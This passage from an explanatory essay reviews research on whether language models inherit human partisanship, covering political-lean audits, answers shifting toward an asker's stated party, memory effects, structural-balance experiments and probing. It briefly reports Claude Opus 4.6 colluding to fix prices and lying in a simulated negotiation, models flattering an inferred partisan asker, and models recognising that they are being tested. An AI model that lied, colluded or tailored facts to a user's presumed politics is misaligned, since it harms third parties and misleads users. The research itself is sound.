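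To take an invented example, suppose that 60% of the writers support party A and 40% support party B. Each rates the believability of political claims from 0 to 1, giving 0.8 to claims from their own party and 0.3 to claims from the other. Every writer is thus a committed partisan, with a gap of 0.50 between the two. If nothing in the prompt suggests who is writing, a model that averages over them gives these ratings:

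- A's claims: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60
- B's claims: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50

The gap is now only 0.10. Most of the partisanship has canceled out, leaving a mild lean toward the larger group. If the two groups were the same size, the lean would disappear, although every writer would be just as partisan as before.

If the prompt includes a slogan that makes it 95% likely that the writer supports A, the ratings become 0.775 for A's claims and 0.325 for B's. (For the slogan to be that informative, A supporters would have to use it about 13 times as often as B supporters.) The gap widens to 0.45, almost that of a real partisan. An equally strong cue for party B would produce the same gap in B's favor. Testing this model only with questions that contain no partisan cues would therefore reveal the lean that remains after averaging but miss most of what the model had learned.

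*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that cues matter in a similar way when models play characters. A model playing one character saw two other characters give different wrong answers to a question. It adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from the character more like its own. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the character descriptions. The results support the point about cues but provide little evidence about politics, because the researchers sorted the characters by overall similarity, not by party.

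The example assumes that both sides are equally partisan, which may not be true. If B's supporters gave 0.9 to their own claims and 0.1 to A's, the model would rate A's claims 0.52 and B's 0.54, and so lean slightly toward the smaller party. The example also assumes that the 60–40 split holds for every topic. People probably write more about the issues their party cares about, so the lean would probably vary by issue. Finally, the example leaves out nonpartisan writers, such as encyclopedia editors, who would shrink the gap. Post-training may work partly by making the model continue text as if one of them were writing it.

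A model's answers may also differ from the average of its training text. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which can make it more accurate than the experts it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) illustrates this with two experts who usually choose wrongly, but in opposite directions. Averaging their choices favors the right one, and a low temperature strengthens that preference. In one of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

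Those experts made their mistakes independently, so their wrong answers were scattered and the right answer was still the most common. But partisans on the same side tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the ratings in the example are chances of agreeing with a claim, and the temperature is so low that the model always gives the more likely answer. Without a cue, it would agree with all of A's claims and be evenly split on B's. With the cue for A, it would agree with all of A's claims and none of B's, a gap of 1.0, twice that of the people it learned from.

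### Drives and their products

Byrnes (2025) writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that people imitate others when they want to, whereas a base model needs no such desire because training directly makes it more likely to produce the words it was shown. A person may, for example, take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they dislike does.

One objection to the whole argument is that the text contains the products of people's social drives, such as slogans, insults and excuses, but not the drives themselves. People defend their allies because they need them, but a model that copies what they say doesn't come to need allies.

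Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) defend a view of this kind in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, using an experiment on 12 post-trained models. Each model saw questions it had already answered correctly on its own, along with answers from seven scripted participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when the researchers told a model that it and the others belonged to Group Blue, and fell to 4.2% when they told it that it belonged to Group Blue and the others to Group Green.

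The models had no reputation to protect and nothing to gain from Group Blue. Soffer and colleagues conclude that models inherit the behavior an evolved motive produces in people, but not the motive. They think this may explain why the effects are smaller than in people and mostly disappear when a model reasons step by step before answering. In a 1990 human study they use for comparison, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to the other group.

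The comparison only partly supports them. Conformity to their own group increased far less in models than in people, but the other group's label reduced conformity by similar amounts, about two-thirds in models and three-quarters in people. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence that models lack a drive.

Byrnes's account also contains a reply to the objection. Byrnes thinks that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" when a model learns to imitate people, because they underlie the behavior. If someone consistently acts to protect a political party, a model may predict that person most simply by representing that goal, and it could then come to act on the goal itself. A model might learn something that works like a motive this way, without any evolutionary history behind it.

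Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the assistant's next task, either a harmless probability problem or a plan to poison a city's water supply. They then had models predict how the coin would land. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time, while the base model generally gave each about a 50% chance. Across many versions of the test, Sonnet 4.5 favored outcomes that led to tasks it preferred, even though it was continuing the user's message and not writing as the assistant. So a trained assistant can have something like a preference that affects text outside its own replies. But post-training produced it, so it is a poor example of inheritance from human text, and it had nothing to do with political sides.

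Human text may also matter less as training changes. Byrnes argues that post-training has so far mostly selected among patterns learned in pretraining, but that heavier reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could weaken the influence of imitation. Partisan habits should then fade, unless they help with the tasks.

### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to treat large models mainly as agents. It compares them to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarizes what many people want and own, but it isn't an agent. On this view, a model is an imperfect summary of human text, and a chatbot is a fictional character that makes the summary easier to use. *AI as social technology*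 (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute) restates the view and calls it a "category error" to think of models as self-motivated agents in the making.

This is compatible with much of the argument for inheritance. A model could contain knowledge of partisanship, imitate it and even lean one way by default without having a motive, just as a library can own far more books from one side and lend out furious pamphlets without having any loyalties. Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be most accurate about situations common in the training text and least accurate about rare or new ones. If so, a model should handle the two big American parties better than the factions of a small country's parliament.

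The comparison with libraries works less well for models that take actions, which libraries can't do. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Defenders of the view could answer that the goal came from the instructions and only the methods came from human text. They may well be right about the goal, but this also means that a model can act like a member of a coalition without any loyalty of its own, because a user can give it a reason to.

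### What each explanation predicts

If a model treats two sides differently, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have learned a general habit of taking sides, which it applies to whatever side it treats as its own (coalitional inheritance). It may be writing what the likely author of the text would write (simple imitation). Or it may be accommodating the user.

Soffer and colleagues argue that a tendency to please the user can't explain their results. The other participants were not the user, so agreeing with them was not a way to please the user. Such a tendency also wouldn't lead a model to agree less with Group Green than with people who have no label. Imitation is harder to rule out, because Tajfel's experiments on arbitrary groups are famous and a model could have learned from written accounts how people behave in them.

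Imitation and coalitional inheritance are also hard to separate in general, because a good imitator applies what it has learned to new cases. They differ in how far from familiar text the behavior persists. The most informative tests would therefore use groups that researchers invent after training and give the model no hint of the user's views. Following alliance theory, researchers could also tell the model only who the new groups' friends and enemies are and see whether it starts to favor some of the new groups.

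| Behavior | Coalitional inheritance | Simple imitation | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default lean | A lean toward one side that persists across topics and follows that side when its positions change | A mild lean toward whoever wrote most about the topic, so it varies by topic | Little lean when the user's views are unknown, or a lean toward what typical users or raters want |
| Alliance tracking | Accurate, and it affects whom the model favors | Accurate for well-documented alliances, with no effect on whom the model favors unless a cue suggests a partisan writer | Mostly used to work out the user's side |
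| Double standards | Present even without cues about the user or the writer | Strong when the prompt suggests a partisan writer, weak otherwise | In favor of the user's side, and reversed when the user's side changes |
| Favoritism toward arbitrary groups | Present whenever the model has a group of its own | Present if the setup resembles known rivalries or experiments | Absent unless the user seems to want it |
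| Extension to new groups | Follows from shared friends and enemies alone | Weaker the less the groups resemble familiar ones | Follows the user's attitude to the groups |

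## Political lean and adjustment to the user

A person or model with a political lean gives answers closer to one side's positions, but doesn't necessarily favor that side's members or believe its claims. A judge may privately want higher taxes on the rich and still sentence a corrupt Democrat as harshly as a corrupt Republican. The difference between political lean and party loyalty shows when a party departs from its usual position. If a Democratic governor proposed a tax cut for millionaires, someone who only leaned left would oppose it, while someone loyal to the Democrats would look for reasons to defend it.

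Most political tests of language models cover policies on which the parties hold familiar positions, so they can detect a political lean but not loyalty to a party. They generally find that models lean left by American standards. But the size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers ask, and its direction can reverse when the user claims to be a Republican.

### Short answers and forced choices

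Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to six AI models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. Eighty percent of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly as high a share of left-only answers. Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as an "anti-woke" chatbot, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers outnumbered them. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on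 conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

The 30-word limit probably exaggerated the lean. A model with room for only one argument has to choose, and a slight preference may decide the choice every time. OpenAI said that it couldn't replicate the results, and Anthropic, which tests its models for bias before each launch, objected that most people don't use its products this way. But Gemini had the same 30 words and usually fitted both sides in, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. (Gemini even offered both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. No other model made a case for conquest.)

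Schaul took the questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers gave 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for political slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, possibly because they were judging from further to the right. That explanation works less well for Democrats, who also saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies.

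Recommending a candidate is closer to taking a side than arguing about taxes is. On October 21, 2026, the research team Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections. The prompt named only the race and told the model to pick one candidate without hedging. Each model could search the web, and Convovo asked about each race three times. The counts below come from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data.

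| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When GPT chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Even a slight preference could produce such lopsided figures, because a model that rates Democrats slightly higher in every race and always gives its most likely answer will always pick the Democrat. The models may also have chosen based on the candidates' positions rather than party loyalty. American candidates' positions follow party so closely that either method would usually lead to the same choice.

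The setup also affected how often the models refused. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so the test can't show which one made Grok refuse. The consumer ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question.

Grok shows how hard it is to assign a model a single political position. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers behind the Stanford study, reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models available in the summer of 2025. About a year later, Grok recommended Republicans in about two-thirds of its answers to Convovo and Democrats in only 6%. The company had released new versions in between, but the task had also changed. In Schaul's test, only four months before Convovo's, Grok still argued for the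 left more often than for the right.

### Writing tasks, languages and wording

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tests what models write, on the grounds that voters often ask chatbots to do something for them and rarely ask for a position. The researchers combined each of 107 policy proposals relevant to Sweden's 2026 election with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and opinion pieces. Each prompt had three versions, one neutral, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models produced 148,302 texts, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con." The researchers have not yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

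With neutral prompts, GPT mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok mostly wrote purely supportive ones on 50. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. Even a neutral prompt could invite a case in favor, for example by asking for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so these results don't show that the models favor every policy. When prompts openly asked for one side, the models followed, on average, 83% to 93% of the favorable prompts and 97% to 99% of the unfavorable ones.

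Bruinsma and colleagues also scored each neutral-prompt text from +2 (fully for the proposal) to −2 (fully against) and compared each model's average with the official positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models, including Grok, were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Closeness to a party also doesn't necessarily show sympathy with it, because parties could score −2, −1, 1 or 2 on a proposal, but never 0. A model that wrote balanced text on every proposal would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest positions.

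Grok differed from the other models mainly on migration, crime and gender. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, it averaged −0.46, while the others averaged +0.83. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports Bruinsma's conclusion that the models don't support any party and are often near the middle of Swedish politics. This is compatible with the American results, because answers that sound like a Democrat's in the United States may be centrist in Sweden.

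The language a model writes in also affects its lean. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, producing about 74,000 passages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favor of a position, ten against it and ten on neutral instructions. The researchers trained a probe to tell the favorable passages from the unfavorable ones, then used it to find where the neutral passages fell between the two, which they call the neutral point. The neutral point has moved if, for example, a model's neutral passages on immigration resemble its pro-immigration passages more in one language than in another.

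They then calculated how much of the systematic variation in the neutral point came from each source. Language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. No language was consistently more conservative than the others. Two languages might differ widely on democracy, but on another topic they might hardly differ or differ in the opposite direction. The researchers translated the prompts only once, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of the translation.

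All this systematic variation made up only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences among the ten neutral passages in each set. These passages answered differently worded requests, which asked, for example, for different kinds of text or about different aspects of the topic. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to a model's position.

Wording also affects models' scores on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001 that researchers often give to language models. It asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 statements and places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order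 and other details. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. Having a model reason in writing before answering also changed the result.

A score in the center of the compass may not indicate moderate views. Debevc and colleagues shuffled the answer options and averaged the scores, so a model that guessed at random, or always picked the first option, would on average score at the exact center. The smallest models scored near the center, possibly because the content of the statements had little effect on their answers.

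### Moderate on average

A model can also appear moderate because its strong opinions average out. Suppose two models answer ten policy questions, scored from −2 for the most liberal answer to +2 for the most conservative. One scores 0 on every question, while the other scores −2 on five and +2 on the rest. Both average 0, but a user who asked the second model any one of these questions would get a strongly partisan answer.

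Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested had moderate averages because their extreme positions on different issues offset each other. A model might stand to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. The researchers told 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide cases as Supreme Court justices and answer 46 survey questions as voters. They then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices and voters. Political scientists build such scales from patterns of agreement, so two legislators who usually vote together end up close together. The results were much the same without the instruction to play a role.

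The models' mix of positions doesn't consistently help the groups in any one coalition, so it doesn't fit alliance theory, which holds that partisans apply principles inconsistently in ways that help their coalition. In that respect, the models look less like committed partisans than like ordinary voters, fewer than 20% of whom hold ideologically consistent views, according to research that Aldahoul and colleagues cite.

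Language models resemble voters, but the causes are probably different. People face some pressure to be consistent because they dislike contradicting themselves, identify with parties and have reputations to protect. None of this applies to a model, so any consistency it has is a by-product of its text and training.

The study by Aldahoul and colleagues counts against the idea that models inherited a general habit of taking sides, because such a habit should make their default answers lean the same way across topics. Simple imitation fits better, because it predicts a lean that varies with who wrote most about each topic. It might also explain why the neutral point depends on the combination of language and topic. But Amayuelas and colleagues found that this pattern matched known cultural differences no better than chance, so any imitation is more complicated than Swedish text making a model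 answer like a typical Swede.

### When the asker names a party

People answer surveys differently depending on who seems to be interviewing them. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) suspected that language models do the same, and that tests of political lean partly measure how models adjust to whoever they infer is testing them. They kept the questions fixed and changed only what the asker revealed about themselves.

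The researchers used three sets of questions: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a series of surveys. In April 2026 they put these to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first asked every question with no introduction, then repeated all the quiz questions and the 500 panel questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans under six conditions. This produced 30,990 responses.

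Törnberg and Schimmel knew how real Democrats and Republicans had answered the panel questions, so they could measure which party a model's answer was closer to. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. In an invented example, a question has four options, from 1 (strongly favor) to 4 (strongly oppose), and a model picks 1. If 60% of Democrats picked 1 and 40% picked 2, the distance to the Democrats is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 steps. If half the Republicans picked 3 and half picked 4, the distance to the Republicans is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 steps. Dividing by the largest possible distance, three steps, gives 0.13 and 0.83, so the model's answer is much closer to the Democrats'.

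With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions. They were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the panel questions and on 70% to 77% of the 500 most divisive ones. They leaned left on the Political Compass Test even though a model that tended to agree with every statement would score slightly to the right. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements in the test that express a right-wing view and 20 that express a left-wing one.

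They then added one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For comparison, they also asked the same questions as a "progressive Democrat." In a follow-up with the 30 most divisive panel questions, they had the models first state which answer the asker "wants to hear" and then give their own.

| Introduction | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | How often models stated that the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
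|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models were then closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, where scores ran from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from about −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. When the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation or at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the pattern was the same but weaker.

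The models adjusted much less to a progressive asker than to a conservative one. Measured by Wasserstein distance, they moved eight times as far toward Republicans for a conservative as toward Democrats for a progressive. The direction of this asymmetry is more reliable than its size. It appeared in every model and held up when the researchers repeated the questions at different temperatures. But the gap is smaller when measured by the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats. That share rose by 10 to 17 points for a progressive and fell by 28 to 62 points for a conservative, a ratio closer to three than to eight.

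Törnberg and Schimmel explain the asymmetry mainly as a ceiling effect. A model that already gives Democratic answers can't move much further toward Democrats, but it can move far toward Republicans. As evidence, they note that the models that initially leaned furthest left also moved furthest right for a conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that real ideological commitment would have produced the reverse, because the most committed models should have moved least.

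With only six models, the correlation of 0.80 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could also arise even if the models did not differ in commitment. If every model ended up giving roughly the answers of a typical Republican, the models that started furthest left would move the most, whatever the reason they moved.

The models may have shifted because they took the sentence about being a Republican as an instruction to answer as a conservative would. In that case, they were playing a persona rather than adjusting to a user. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that, even without an introduction, the models identified the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time, so they had expectations about the asker that didn't depend on any instruction. This is a fair point about the default prompt, but it doesn't show how the models interpreted the Republican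 introduction. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift almost certainly comes from following instructions.

They also suggest that the default lean may be partly an adjustment to the user. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 responses, often because of the multiple-choice format. Many people think of academics as left-leaning, so the models may have been tailoring their answers to an imagined academic. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher barely changed the results, as one would expect if they had already assumed this.

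But another of their experiments suggests that the imagined professor explains only a small part of the lean. On the 30 most divisive questions, they introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree who had received one in the mail, or a student doing civics homework. If the models' answers leaned left because they were adjusted to suit an academic, introducing the asker as a retiree should have changed them noticeably. The conservative introduction moved the answers right by 0.47, but on the same scale the retiree moved them by only 0.03, the ordinary American by about 0.04 and the student hardly at all. The models may also predict that retirees want Democratic answers, but that prediction would have little to do with academics. And a model that favors an answer may attribute that answer to the asker, so the 75% figure could be a result of the lean instead of its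 cause.

The most likely interpretation is that models lean left by default, and that this lean doesn't depend much on which nonpartisan person they imagine but shifts easily when someone names a party.

### Memory and everyday use

Few people start a question by saying they are a conservative Republican, but chatbots with a memory feature can draw on earlier conversations. A user may have mentioned a church, a union or a favorite politician months before asking about an election.

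In the last days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Two AI models from different companies scored the slant of each answer from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The models had no information about which answers had used memory.

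ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers asked twice under each setting to measure how much answers differ by chance before attributing any difference to memory. Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. It also increased differences in slant by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, beyond those that arose by chance.

Memory had a small effect overall, although it changed some individual answers a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. The judges found only two such endorsements in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Otherwise the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. The analysis is preliminary, and it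 may somewhat understate the effect of knowing the user, because a model can often still see a user's name and approximate location with memory off.

Real memories contain many details at once, so this audit can't show which ones mattered. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) instead planted notes about the user in the memory of AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search. The agents then answered questions about the midterms. For each question, every agent received the same search results, but the note about the user varied. Hagar ran 3,000 trials with six models.

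A note identifying the user as a Republican and a note saying the user distrusted mainstream media each shifted the agents' citations toward right-leaning sources. The note about distrust also raised the rate at which agents cited sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. A stated preference for a particular publisher had the largest effect, raising the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. The search results never changed, so the models must have chosen differently from the same material.

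The Princeton researchers, by contrast, found no substantial difference in the sources ChatGPT used. The two results may differ because Hagar's notes stated the user's party or preferences, whereas ChatGPT had only what its users had happened to mention. That would also help explain why the Princeton effect was so much smaller than the shifts Törnberg and Schimmel found. Their models were told the asker's party and often had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to give a Republican the same facts with a different emphasis.

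### Loyalty or service

A model that gives Republican answers to Republicans and Democratic answers to Democrats isn't behaving like a loyal member of either party. A Democratic canvasser may also sound conservative when talking to a rural voter, but still wants that voter to choose the Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel found no such hidden aim in their models, which gave up the answers they had leaned toward, most completely on the kinds of questions that matter most to partisans.

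"Service to the user" describes this adjustment better than "loyalty" does, although it doesn't always serve the user well. Schaul reports that people in the Dartmouth and Stanford study preferred neutral answers, even to answers that matched their own party's views. And a user who distrusts the mainstream media isn't necessarily asking for conspiracy theories. Models may be answering according to a crude idea of what someone like the user wants.

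Researchers could test whether a model adjusts to the individual or to a stereotype of their party by using users who disagree with their own party. If a Republican mentions supporting a carbon tax and then asks about climate policy, a model that adjusts to the person should become more favorable to the tax. If it becomes less favorable, it is adjusting to a stereotype of Republicans.

Testing for loyalty would require a second user. Törnberg and Schimmel sent each question separately, so loyalty to one user could not carry over to the next. A researcher could have a model help a Republican campaign for a week, then summarize a debate for a new user who gives no sign of their politics. If the model only adjusts to its current user, its summary should be no more favorable to the Republican than if it had spent the week working for the Democrats.

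## Keeping track of who sides with whom

A model can keep track of who belongs to which side without being loyal to any of them, though loyalty would require some such record. A neutral historian of the First World War has to know that Italy was Germany's ally at the start of 1914 and at war with Germany by the end of 1916. A historian who took a side would show it in other ways, for example by calling one army's killings reprisals and the other's atrocities.

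### The enemy of my enemy

Pinsof's cue of transitivity, or having the same friends and enemies, has an older and more exact form in four rules that the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946: the friend of a friend is a friend, the friend of an enemy is an enemy, the enemy of a friend is an enemy, and the enemy of an enemy is a friend. Relationships that obey these rules have structural balance. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) explains that Cartwright and Harary later restated the idea in terms of networks. Among three people, each friendship counts as +1 and each enmity as −1, and the triad is balanced if the product of the three values is +1.

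Suppose Ames, Burke and Cole are senators. Ames and Burke are friends (+1), and Burke and Cole are enemies (−1). If Ames also likes Cole, the product is (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1, and Ames has two friends who are enemies of each other. Changing any one sign resolves the conflict, so Ames can drop Cole, drop Burke or get them to make up. If Ames drops Cole, the product is (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1, and Ames and Burke are allied against Cole.

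When every triad in a larger group is balanced, either everyone is friends or the group has split into two hostile camps. *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010) describes Davis's weaker version of balance from the 1960s, which drops the rule that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. Three people can then all be enemies of each other, so a group can split into more than two camps.

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, tested whether the ties within a group of models end up following these rules. Each of three copies of a model started with a positive or negative tie to each of the other two, giving six ties and 64 possible starting patterns. In each of ten rounds, every copy read the current ties and then kept or changed its own. Cisneros-Velarde ran each pattern ten times and repeated the procedure in six settings. The settings differed in whether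 the prompt called the ties relationships, appraisals or opinions, and in which ties a copy compared before updating its own.

The results depended heavily on the setting. Llama 3 70B reached balance, in either Heider's or Davis's sense, in 19% to 100% of runs, and the smaller Llama 3 8B did so in 0% to 98%. Mistral reached it in 8% to 23% of runs and refused to answer in one setting. Five of the 64 starting patterns (7.8%) are already balanced, and in two settings Mistral's runs ended in balance at exactly that rate.

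Even the high rates of balance are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the balanced Llama triads consisted of three friends. A model with a general tendency toward friendly relations would produce that result without using the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend. In one setting, Llama 3 70B reached the different balanced patterns about equally often, but it reached balance in only 19% of runs.

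*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 language-model simulations of social behavior, re-tests this experiment. The original prompts stated who was friends with whom and asked whether an agent's new opinion of another would be negative or positive. The auditors hid these labels, gave the agents varied backgrounds and had them talk in a group, so each had to work out the relationships from the conversation. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

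When the auditors made the changes separately, removing the hints that gave away the theory lowered the rate by 26 percentage points, and varied backgrounds lowered it by 14. Conversation alone had almost no effect, so the drop probably wasn't caused by agents failing to work out who liked whom. Every leading model the auditors tried could identify the purpose of the original prompt, and agents given that prompt often cited Heider's theory when deciding whom to like.

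The auditors overstate their result when they say that balance "vanishes" without the hints. If they counted balanced triads as Cisneros-Velarde did, 34% is still more than four times the rate for random ties, though friendliness could explain much of it. Their most useful observation is that agents that had befriended two mutual enemies typically remarked on the conflict and then kept both friends, so they had tracked the sides without picking one.

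Whether a model recognizes an experiment matters more for some questions than for others. A model that names Heider's rule and applies it correctly knows the rule, so it has at least part of what tracking requires. But we then learn little from its behavior about whether it would take sides when nothing in the prompt resembled a psychology textbook. This problem is common. Six leading models correctly identified the purpose of the audited simulations 65% of the time from the instructions alone. The auditors suggest using models trained only on old text, which for this experiment would mean text from before 1946.

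### Reading sides from text

Outside the laboratory, a model usually has to infer who sides with whom. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B could tell Democrats from Republicans by their posts. They used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a partisan forum. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, on which random guessing would get about 0.5 and perfect guessing 1.

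GPT-4o scored only 0.61 when given a Reddit user's comments from a single nonpolitical forum. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined its guesses about each user, counting only the most confident ones. On Debate.org, the models inferred a person's party almost as well from posts about religion (0.74) as from posts about politics (0.75). Posts about sports and music were less revealing, although Taylor Swift was among the names that made the models more confident. The models can therefore infer which side a stranger is on from indirect cues, but they could do this with a fixed set of stereotypes. The study didn't test whether they revise their guesses when alliances shift.

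Tam used a probe to look for this kind of knowledge inside Llama 3.1 8B. The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers that layer 18 computes for a congressional tweet by a weight, then adds the results to get a partisan score. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic ones −0.086, a gap of almost two standard deviations. The fitted weights define a direction in the model's internal space that separated the parties much better than the direction from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one (0.935 compared with 0.715).

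Tam then had the model complete 150 political prompts while removing or strengthening the partisan component of those numbers. With the component removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally, as a senator from Vermont. But it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and predicted a public health crisis if Obamacare were repealed. Either some partisan information lies outside this direction or later layers restore it.

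Strengthening the component changed whom the model cited as well as what it argued. On a $15 minimum wage, the model cited a favorable study from the Economic Policy Institute when pushed left and an unfavorable one from the libertarian Cato Institute when pushed right. When pushed right on Medicare for All, it invented a quotation about a "massive tax increase" from Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. The positions it gave speakers were less reliable than its choice of speaker. When pushed left on adding judges to the Supreme Court, it had Barack Obama call the idea a "grave threat" to democracy, which was mostly a Republican argument.

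The direction also affected the model's answers to some questions that don't mention politics. The model suggested moving to Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and to Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. The model links congressmen, think tanks, cities and arguments in this way, so it has learned much of what an observer of American coalitions knows.

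A probe shows that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Steering is better evidence that it does, but doesn't show how the model reasons about a new case, such as whether a party will forgive a senator who votes against it.

A probe can also pick up anything that happens to differ between the two sets of examples. In the follow-up study, Tam found that the assistant scored 0.169 on average, on the Republican side, even while writing balanced answers. About two-thirds of this was a constant that came from the congressional tweets used in the analysis. The feature that contributed most responds to numbered lists, cited statistics and a formal tone. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted for this feature, so the assistant scored as slightly Republican partly because it wrote in this style.

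This leaves open whether a model's representation of the parties includes a preference between them. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) studied this in *Persona Perspectives* by measuring where Llama 3.1 8B places 9,493 common words on two internal scales, one from liberal to conservative and the other from good to bad. They built each scale from pairs of opposite words and repeated the measurement under four system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

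| System prompt | Relation between the political scale and the good–bad scale |
|---|---|
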